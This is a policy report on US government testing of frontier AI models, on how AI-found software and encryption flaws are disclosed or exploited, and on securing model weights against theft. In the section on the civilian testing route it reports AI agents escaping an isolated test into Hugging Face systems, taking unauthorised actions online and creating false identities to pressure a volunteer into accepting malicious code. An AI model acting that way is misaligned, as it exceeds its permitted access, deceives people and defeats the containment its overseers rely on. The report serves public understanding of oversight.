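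By the end of August it was still unclear whether the programme had started. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but as DiMolfetta pointed out, he did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service like any other customer, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving a model for security testing. The framework is meant only for security testing. Kosiba discussed the agency's wish to obtain and use AI as well as to examine it, and he did not separate the two.

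### The civilian route

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities.

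By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Commercial models refuse many harmful requests, so testing the ordinary version mostly measures how well the refusals work. Testers need a version that complies with such requests to find out what a criminal could do after bypassing the safeguards, or what a foreign intelligence service could do after stealing the weights.

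Such tests are themselves risky, so testers need secure facilities as well as good test questions. In July an OpenAI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test that was supposed to take place in an isolated environment. OpenAI had loosened its safeguards for the test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed in August that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no real harm.

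Although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, its agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part in its evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The NSA has been a member since the taskforce began in 2024.

### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security made the civilian institute the main point of contact for developers and had it run voluntary tests, while the NSA's AI Security Center was to build up classified testing of models' hacking ability. By the time NSPM-11 revoked the memorandum in June 2026, the institute and the NSA were already competing for the testing role.

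In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The tests would have been compulsory, but only for models sold to governments. The Washington Post reported that month that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. Before the executive order came out, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* cited unnamed people familiar with the drafts who said the NSA might handle the classified tests. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could hack, but he wanted Commerce to have a role too.

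Executive Order 14409 mostly favours the intelligence side. It puts the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) in charge of the benchmark and the framework, and requires them to consult Commerce (acting through NIST). But the NSA Director does not have to consult Commerce before deciding on the threshold, and the order does not mention CAISI. Three days later, NSPM-11 expanded the NSA's role by giving the NSA Director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Officials would publish these methods only "where appropriate".

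Both documents left CAISI's agreements in place, along with the title of "primary point of contact" for testing commercial AI that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given it. A developer with a new model can therefore go to either office, and probably goes to both. VandeHei reported that three companies told both the NSA and CAISI when they made unexpectedly fast progress in 2026 on the mathematics behind encryption.

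### Who should do the testing?

One argument for having the NSA test AI models is that its staff break into well-defended networks for a living, so they can tell whether a model's attack would work on a real target or only in an exercise. They can also build tests around flaws and techniques that the government would never publish. Keeping the tests secret also helps, because public tests tend to leak into training data, and later models then score well partly because they have seen the answers. A classified benchmark avoids this problem and doesn't show foreign intelligence services which abilities most worry American officials.

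VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to test top models by attacking them and to deal with an encryption crisis. The claim about testing seems exaggerated, given CAISI's 40 evaluations. It is more plausible for the hardest hacking tests, since the NSA employs tens of thousands of people and CAISI is tiny by comparison.

The case against having the NSA test AI models is that it also wants to use them. A model that can break into a Russian ministry is both a danger to Americans and a tool for the agency. The New York Times reported in August, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An examiner with that interest might recommend holding a model back so that the agency could use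 it first, or might keep quiet about an ability it hoped to exploit. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done either with an AI model. But it hid a similar interest, and misled experts, when it advised NIST on the Dual EC random number generator.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In June, a claim spread on social media that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Tom's Hardware reported that the writer whose account had started the story then called that version false and said the model had taken part in an authorised internal test under specific simulated conditions. Because no results were published, outsiders could not check how impressive the test had been.

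CAISI has a better record of openness than the NSA. In 2024 it and its British counterpart published joint reports on their tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This advantage may be shrinking, because CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, and a secretary who wants to sell American AI abroad may not welcome a bad result. Still, CAISI doesn't break into networks, so it has no use of its own for a hacking tool.

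Classified testing also needs classified computers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of advanced chips on the secret cloud networks, which Amazon mostly runs, had made it harder for the NSA, the CIA and other agencies to test or use the newest models. Amazon has announced a $50 billion expansion of its government cloud. Until enough of it is ready, a developer could give the NSA a model for 30 days and the agency might not finish its tests in that time.

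*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for making the NSA Director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to notice errors. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, though cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work under long-term government contracts and take no money from AI developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order has none, so a company cannot tell why a competitor received a powerful defensive tool before it did.

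The criteria would be useful and require few resources. The assessors would be independent of AI companies, but less independent of the NSA. Liu's list of candidates includes a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses that has done mathematical research for the NSA for decades. She counts such relationships as an advantage, because the centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The centres could catch technical mistakes, but they would be badly placed to tell the NSA, their main customer, that it was judging a model by how useful it was for spying.

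It would be better for the NSA to write and run the classified hacking tests while a civilian body stayed in charge of the process, including setting the threshold and deciding what to tell the developer and the public. CAISI's agreements already allow for classified tests and evaluators from other agencies, so the government could do much of this without a new law. A civilian body could also test for other dangers. The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability, but a model that helps people make biological weapons might be at least as dangerous as one that helps them hack.

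### Has the government blocked any models?

VandeHei compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" in his article of 6 December. Two cases from June lend some support to his unsourced claim that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

Executive Order 14409 does not allow officials to reject a model. Section 3(c) states only that section 3 does not authorise a mandatory approval process. It does not prohibit one, although press reports have described it that way. Officials can still rely on other laws or ask a company to wait, and they did both within a month of the signing.

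The first case was the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, after which Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. The order barred even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees from using the models. Lawyers at Paul Weiss pointed out that the government had acted after release, and that doing so would not always work, particularly with open-source models. They also mentioned news reports that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

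Less than two weeks after that order, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government wanted OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before. According to an unnamed source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. The source denied that the administration was becoming stricter in general and said it had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI released the model to the public in July, so the request delayed it by a few weeks at most. But if the source is right, a cabinet secretary was asking for government approval about three weeks after the President had signed an order that did not require it. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what the same department did to Anthropic.

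These two cases may be part of what VandeHei meant by "several models". The Commerce Department was the agency publicly involved in both, and the action against Anthropic may have hurt the NSA. Two unnamed people told Defense One (2026) that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose access to Mythos because of the export controls, though one of the two thought the agency could keep using earlier versions. If the NSA had been directing the decision, it would probably have protected its own access first.

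This helps to reconcile VandeHei's article with the NSA's statement two days later that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". The agency told Lotz that its work with the companies let them develop AI "at full speed with confidence". The statement covers only the NSA's own conduct, whereas VandeHei attributed the rejections to the administration. His claim that the NSA itself slows some models conflicts with the statement, unless the agency sees a delay for testing as part of making a model secure. Most likely, officials sometimes hold models back informally, for weeks rather than years, and the NSA advises on these decisions but does not make them. The NSA's role is the least certain part of this explanation, because a classified warning from the agency to the Secretary of Commerce would leave no public trace.

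Informal vetoes are worse than a licensing law in some ways. A company that loses a licence usually gets reasons and can appeal, and its competitors can see the rule. None of this applies when a company agrees to a quiet request, and the public doesn't learn what the problem was. The main argument for informal vetoes is speed, since officials can respond to a dangerous model within days. Officials can also withdraw a bad decision without changing a law, as they did with Anthropic's models.

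The policy also has a competitive downside, though it is harder to measure. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) warned that the government could slow American developers while Chinese developers face no such limit. It also reported that, in two security evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, holding back an American model protects the public less than officials hope, because attackers can use a Chinese one.

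### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump assigned broader AI policy to a task force he calls the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Neither account lists Lutnick, though both may be incomplete.

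The announcement came days after leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. This is his inference, but it fits the direction of policy since May. Trump also told the group to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, so its assignment is much wider than intelligence.

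The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force agreed to commission a report from the President's council of science advisers on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biological and other dual-use applications, and risks in the control of models and accountability for them.

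## Who decides whether a weakness found by AI is fixed or exploited?

A model good enough at hacking to interest the NSA's testers will also find flaws in software that people use. An agency that learns of such a flaw can tell the software's maker, so that everyone gets a fix, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Officials call this an equities decision because both spies and defenders have a stake, or equity, in the outcome.

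### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has had a formal procedure for these decisions since 2010 but kept the rules mostly secret until November 2017. The charter it then released, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

An agency submits any flaw it finds that is new and not publicly known. The NSA runs the secretariat that receives these submissions, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Other agencies then have five working days to accept or dispute the submitting agency's recommendation. Disputes go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if its members cannot agree. The members come from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce,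 Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA takes part through the Defense Department, with both its code-breakers and its defenders represented. The health department has no permanent seat but can join discussions that concern it.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the intelligence the flaw could produce and whether the agency has another way to get it. It also considers the harm to American companies and to relations with allies if the secret came out. When the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

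Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter, had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes a blog post in which he argued that the government needs some secret flaws to find and stop highly skilled adversaries that it might otherwise never notice. His argument is reasonable because a government that disclosed every flaw would have much more trouble watching a hostile intelligence service.

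Exceptions to the normal process are harder to assess. An agency can keep a flaw out of it if an agreement with a foreign government or a private company restricts what the agency may reveal, or if the flaw belongs to a particularly sensitive operation. A firm that sells hacking tools can therefore keep the flaws they use out of the process by requiring secrecy in the contract. The agency reports such cases to the board's chair, but the other members don't vote on them.

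The government also publishes few numbers. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year. Agencies had submitted 29 of the disclosed flaws that year, and the other 10 were flaws that the government had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered, so the yearly review does release some secrets. But the number of flaws that agencies kept is classified, so outsiders can't calculate what share they disclosed. The law also requires ODNI to publish how many of the disclosed flaws the makers repaired, but ODNI reported that the number was unknown. When Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* came out, ODNI had released no count for any other year, though it should have had counts going back to 2018.

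In 2015 the NSA stated that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The agency did not say when it disclosed them, so it may have used some of them first. One very dangerous flaw among the remaining 9 percent could also matter more than all the others.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers. It could take over a machine through the network, without anyone clicking a link or opening a file. The Washington Post reported in 2017, citing former officials, that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and obtained a great deal of intelligence with it. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but they kept the tool.

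In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools and offered to auction the rest. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the files. The NSA then warned Microsoft, according to the press accounts. Microsoft postponed all its February 2017 security updates and released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

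On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that spread between computers using EternalBlue, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England, the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost at £92 million. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

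NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread far beyond Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost up to $300 million and had to rebuild its computer network. The drug maker Merck lost several hundred million dollars. NotPetya spread between machines using stolen passwords as well as the NSA's tool, so it would have done some of this damage without the tool.

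Microsoft had released a repair two months before WannaCry struck, but many organisations take much longer than that to update their computers. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, these organisations would have had about five years to update, and far fewer machines would have been open to attack. It is unclear whether the NSA ever submitted the flaw to the equities process.

An agency reveals a little of its method every time it uses a hacking tool, so others can obtain the tool without stealing it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group may have captured them by observing an NSA attack.

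The leak led to demands for openness, and Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the new charter as a response to them. The NSA's behaviour may have changed too. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and, unusually, took public credit for finding it.

### How AI changes the decision

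Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A board of ten member bodies that meets once a month and allows five days for each response could not review that many cases individually. It would have to apply general rules, such as disclosing every flaw found in hospital equipment.

Companies also find many of these flaws before any agency does. The equities process binds only the government, so Anthropic or Google can report a flaw directly to the software's maker without asking the board. The government can then keep the flaw secret only if the company tells it first and agrees to wait before telling the maker. Even if the company tells both at once, an agency can have a short time to use the flaw before it is fixed. In 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told US agencies about flaws in its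 products before releasing fixes. Microsoft said this helped the government protect itself, but the same information would have helped the NSA attack others.

The most important change is in rediscovery, the chance that somebody else finds the same flaw. Suppose a secret flaw gives an agency intelligence worth $10 million a year, and a rival who found it would do $100 million of damage before anyone repaired it. If the chance of a rival finding it is 6 percent a year, the expected damage is $6 million, so keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile. Above the break-even point of 10 percent, the agency should disclose it. At 30 percent, for example, the expected damage is $30 million.

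The flaw is also likely to stay secret for less time. If the chance of a rival finding it is 6 percent a year, there is a 73 percent chance that none has found it after five years. At 30 percent a year, that chance falls to 17 percent.

The lower rate is realistic for the period before AI. In a 2017 study of more than 200 secret flaws, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of them a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, put rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent. The 30 percent rate is invented for the example, but AI could easily produce a rate that high. If five rival teams each independently have a 7 percent chance of finding a flaw in a year, the chance that at least one finds it is about 30 percent.

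Even this may be too low for a flaw that an AI model found. Any other organisation with access to Mythos could use it to examine the same software as the NSA, and a Chinese model of similar strength might find the same flaws.

The best argument against disclosing flaws comes from Dan Geer, a security expert at In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund. In 2014 he asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, repairing one takes away a meaningful part of an enemy's supply. If they are dense, the enemy uses another, and the agency has lost a source of intelligence for very little protection. Thousands of findings from one model might suggest that flaws are dense. But AI also makes it possible to find and repair most of the flaws in an important program, which was impractical for human researchers. And if flaws are that common, an agency loses less by disclosing one because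 it can find another.

Disclosing a weakness is also risky, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it fixed, and AI makes this faster. Defenders therefore need patches to reach users quickly, especially for equipment that nobody routinely updates. WannaCry mostly hit computers for which a patch already existed.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to handle the large number of weaknesses found by AI. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

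The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that several companies do not examine the same program while others go unchecked. It also finds flaws itself and checks that reported ones are real, since false or duplicate reports can overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. It then decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute them.

The clearinghouse is a sensible answer to the shortage of people who repair software. Putting the Treasury in charge also helps, because it has no hackers who would want to keep the flaws. But section 2(d) has no rule on whether the NSA may use a flaw it learns about through the clearinghouse while the repair is under way, and it does not mention the equities process. The charter for that process applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which seems to include being told by a company.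 A confidentiality agreement with that company might then trigger the charter's exception for private partners.

A short rule could settle this by requiring that flaws reported to the clearinghouse be used only for repair. Companies would have more reason to report flaws, and the NSA could still look for others itself. The clearinghouse would also need very good security, since a list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be at least as tempting to thieves as the NSA's tools were.

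### The encryption findings of 2026

Deciding whether to fix or exploit a weakness is much harder when it is in the mathematics of encryption than when it is in one company's software. Thousands of products may use the same mathematics, and replacing it takes years.

The episode became public only in late November and December, but VandeHei traces it to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling officials about their progress. By his account, they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. One fear was that China might steal the unfinished work and complete it.

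The Reuters story in Geo News roughly dates the pause, citing unnamed sources who said that Anthropic had been in "a holding pattern" since October and that Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the New York Times's report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA has not confirmed the request.

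On 30 November Anthropic published a separate result, which many people confused with the private findings. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards the government wants everybody to adopt. Anthropic wrote that it was now "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). But independent cryptographers cited in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) said the attack would need even more computing power than older attacks that are already impractical.

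On 2 December, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. With CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, it also said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went further than the agency's statements.

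Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave some independent support. Its technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, but he too saw no immediate threat. Eight technology companies supported the NSA's advice the same day (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

In the joint statement of 5 December, which Anthropic published, the two companies confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their findings. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and that the companies had promptly reported them to the government.

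| | Anthropic's published result | The private findings |
|---|---|---|
| **What it concerns** | Mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some older cryptography now protecting the internet |
| **Practical threat** | None with foreseeable computers | Not immediate, according to the companies and both governments |
| **Public details** | Anthropic published the papers | The companies withhold the methods and exact discovery dates |

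The companies are also restricting how much their models will help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The federal government's deadline is 2030.

Speed matters because foreign intelligence services already store encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Fixing a software flaw protects a computer from then on, but no fix can protect a message an attacker has already copied, so every month of delay adds to what the attacker may eventually read. The NSA collects foreign messages for the same purpose, and leaked rules from 2009 let it keep encrypted ones for as long as it might take to break them.

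The advice to switch is still sound. Anthropic's doubts about lattices concern a distant possibility, whereas two companies have independently found a weakness in the older systems. Organisations should also make their encryption easy to replace, as the NSA advises, in case the new mathematics proves weaker than expected.

### Should the research continue?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust encryption only because experts have spent decades publicly trying to break it. She adds that a pause in America would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery, and defenders would learn of it later. Goldwasser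 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as Fortune disclosed, but her argument does not depend on that.

The argument is strongest against a long pause. Anthropic lost nearly two months, according to one of the Reuters sources, and some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese developer may have had a model by December that was as capable as the ones that worried officials in the summer. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

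A short pause is easier to defend. This research needs expensive models and a lot of computing power, so fewer people can repeat it than could repeat a discovery made with pencil and paper. A few weeks could give a company time to secure its files and the government time to prepare its advice. If the work continues in a building with poor security, China might also steal the attack sooner than its own researchers would have found it.

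The companies' position is unclear. Their joint statement cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, although both companies had reportedly paused. The next day, Sam Altman said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

The NSA is reportedly considering much stricter rules, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography and limits on what commercial customers can do with AI models in this field. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government had classified it. Industry leaders and independent experts say such controls would harm national security (Geller,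 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

The voluntary review of 1981 was milder than the reported pause because it let research continue and gave authors a way to appeal. The companies could presumably refuse the NSA's request, but no one has published a procedure for appealing it. A researcher at Anthropic who thinks the pause is a mistake also has much less freedom than a professor had under the 1981 review, because Anthropic controls both the model and the results.

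### Did the NSA act as a protector?

The warning of 2 December is good evidence that it did. If foreign governments follow the NSA's advice, the agency loses a chance to read their messages, so if it cared only about spying, it would have had reason to stay silent. The NSA also published detailed instructions, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected.

But the secret was already getting out by then. Three companies knew of the progress, rumours were spreading online, and The Information had reported a pause at OpenAI two days earlier. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue only after thieves had the tool. This time the government warned everybody without any known theft, but the agency still gave up less by disclosing than it would have in the summer.

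Withholding the method is also reasonable for now, because publishing it would help attackers while most systems still use the old mathematics. The NSA can benefit from the same delay. If the agency has the method, it could use it on foreign governments that are slow to switch and on messages it has already stored, even while sincerely helping Americans protect themselves.

Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA is doing this, or whether it knew of the weaknesses before the companies did. It is also unclear whether the Equities Review Board considered them. The charter makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in any cryptography it has approved, which would include RSA and elliptic curves, but the joint statement does not mention the process. Because the companies are also withholding their exact discovery dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the NSA knew before it warned the public.

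## Can intelligence agencies keep model weights from being stolen?

A foreign service might steal several things from an AI developer, including an unfinished attack on encryption. The weights are usually the most valuable, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the model. Agencies such as the NSA can make stealing the weights much harder, but they probably can't prevent it if a leading state makes it a priority, and they have lost very large secrets of their own.

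### What a thief gains and still lacks

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million training GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Someone who steals the weights avoids both the cost of training and the developer's checks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the safeguards trained into the model and distribute the unrestricted version.

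Someone who stole a model's weights would still need advanced chips to run it, and serving millions of customers takes many thousands of them. US export controls make these chips harder for a Chinese company to buy. The thief would also lack the people who built the model and know how to improve it. Stolen weights fall behind newer models within months unless the thief can steal the next version.

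Know-how can also leak, and it is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better, and says a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. Weights can't leak this way because, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes, nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on by word of mouth.

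### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field now describe weight security in the terms of RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing passwords and other credentials
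- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks
- physical intrusion, up to a military takeover
- tampering with suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably too difficult for criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore be vulnerable to these eight. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

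| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that prevents copying, two independent layers of defence |
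| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight layers |

The levels reflect expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

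### Where developers stood in 2026

Outsiders mostly have to estimate how well a developer protects its weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3.

Anthropic's own assessment is consistent with this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. Its admission about its own security is good evidence, since companies have an incentive to sound safer than they are, but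 it knows less about its competitors' security.

The known incidents mostly involve people who already had some access. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole more than 500 of the company's confidential files, including some about its AI chips, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. They could use that model for about two weeks but did not get its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and blocked it the same day. Foreign services may also try to get people hired. Nextgov/FCW reported in December that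 Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there.

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models belonged to Meta and the French developer Mistral, and both companies had given copies to outsiders before the leaks. No public evidence shows that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. But national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the operations they knew of by top states never became public, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance.

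### Work towards SL5

The SL5 Task Force published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, and security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed.

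Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building with no internet connection. Only tested and signed code runs there. Researchers work outside the enclave on a larger network that is also cut off from the internet. They can send requests to the model and receive answers.

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concluded that companies could already build an SL5 centre for inference, which means running a finished model. This goes further than RAND's conclusion two years earlier. The design uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Because the centre would have limited connections and fixed software, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials. It would not protect a model during training.

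Official standards are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft written for NIST, examines the gaps in protection for AI data centres. A NIST workshop in July included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI (NIST, 2026).

Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolation. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes mainly tested how much productivity the company would lose. They lacked equally strong physical security, so they were well short of SL5.

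### The main defences

A company can keep weights encrypted on a disk or a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step. But Thiergart and colleagues think current products fall short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor for this protection, and commercial products generally aren't designed to withstand a physical attack on the chip.

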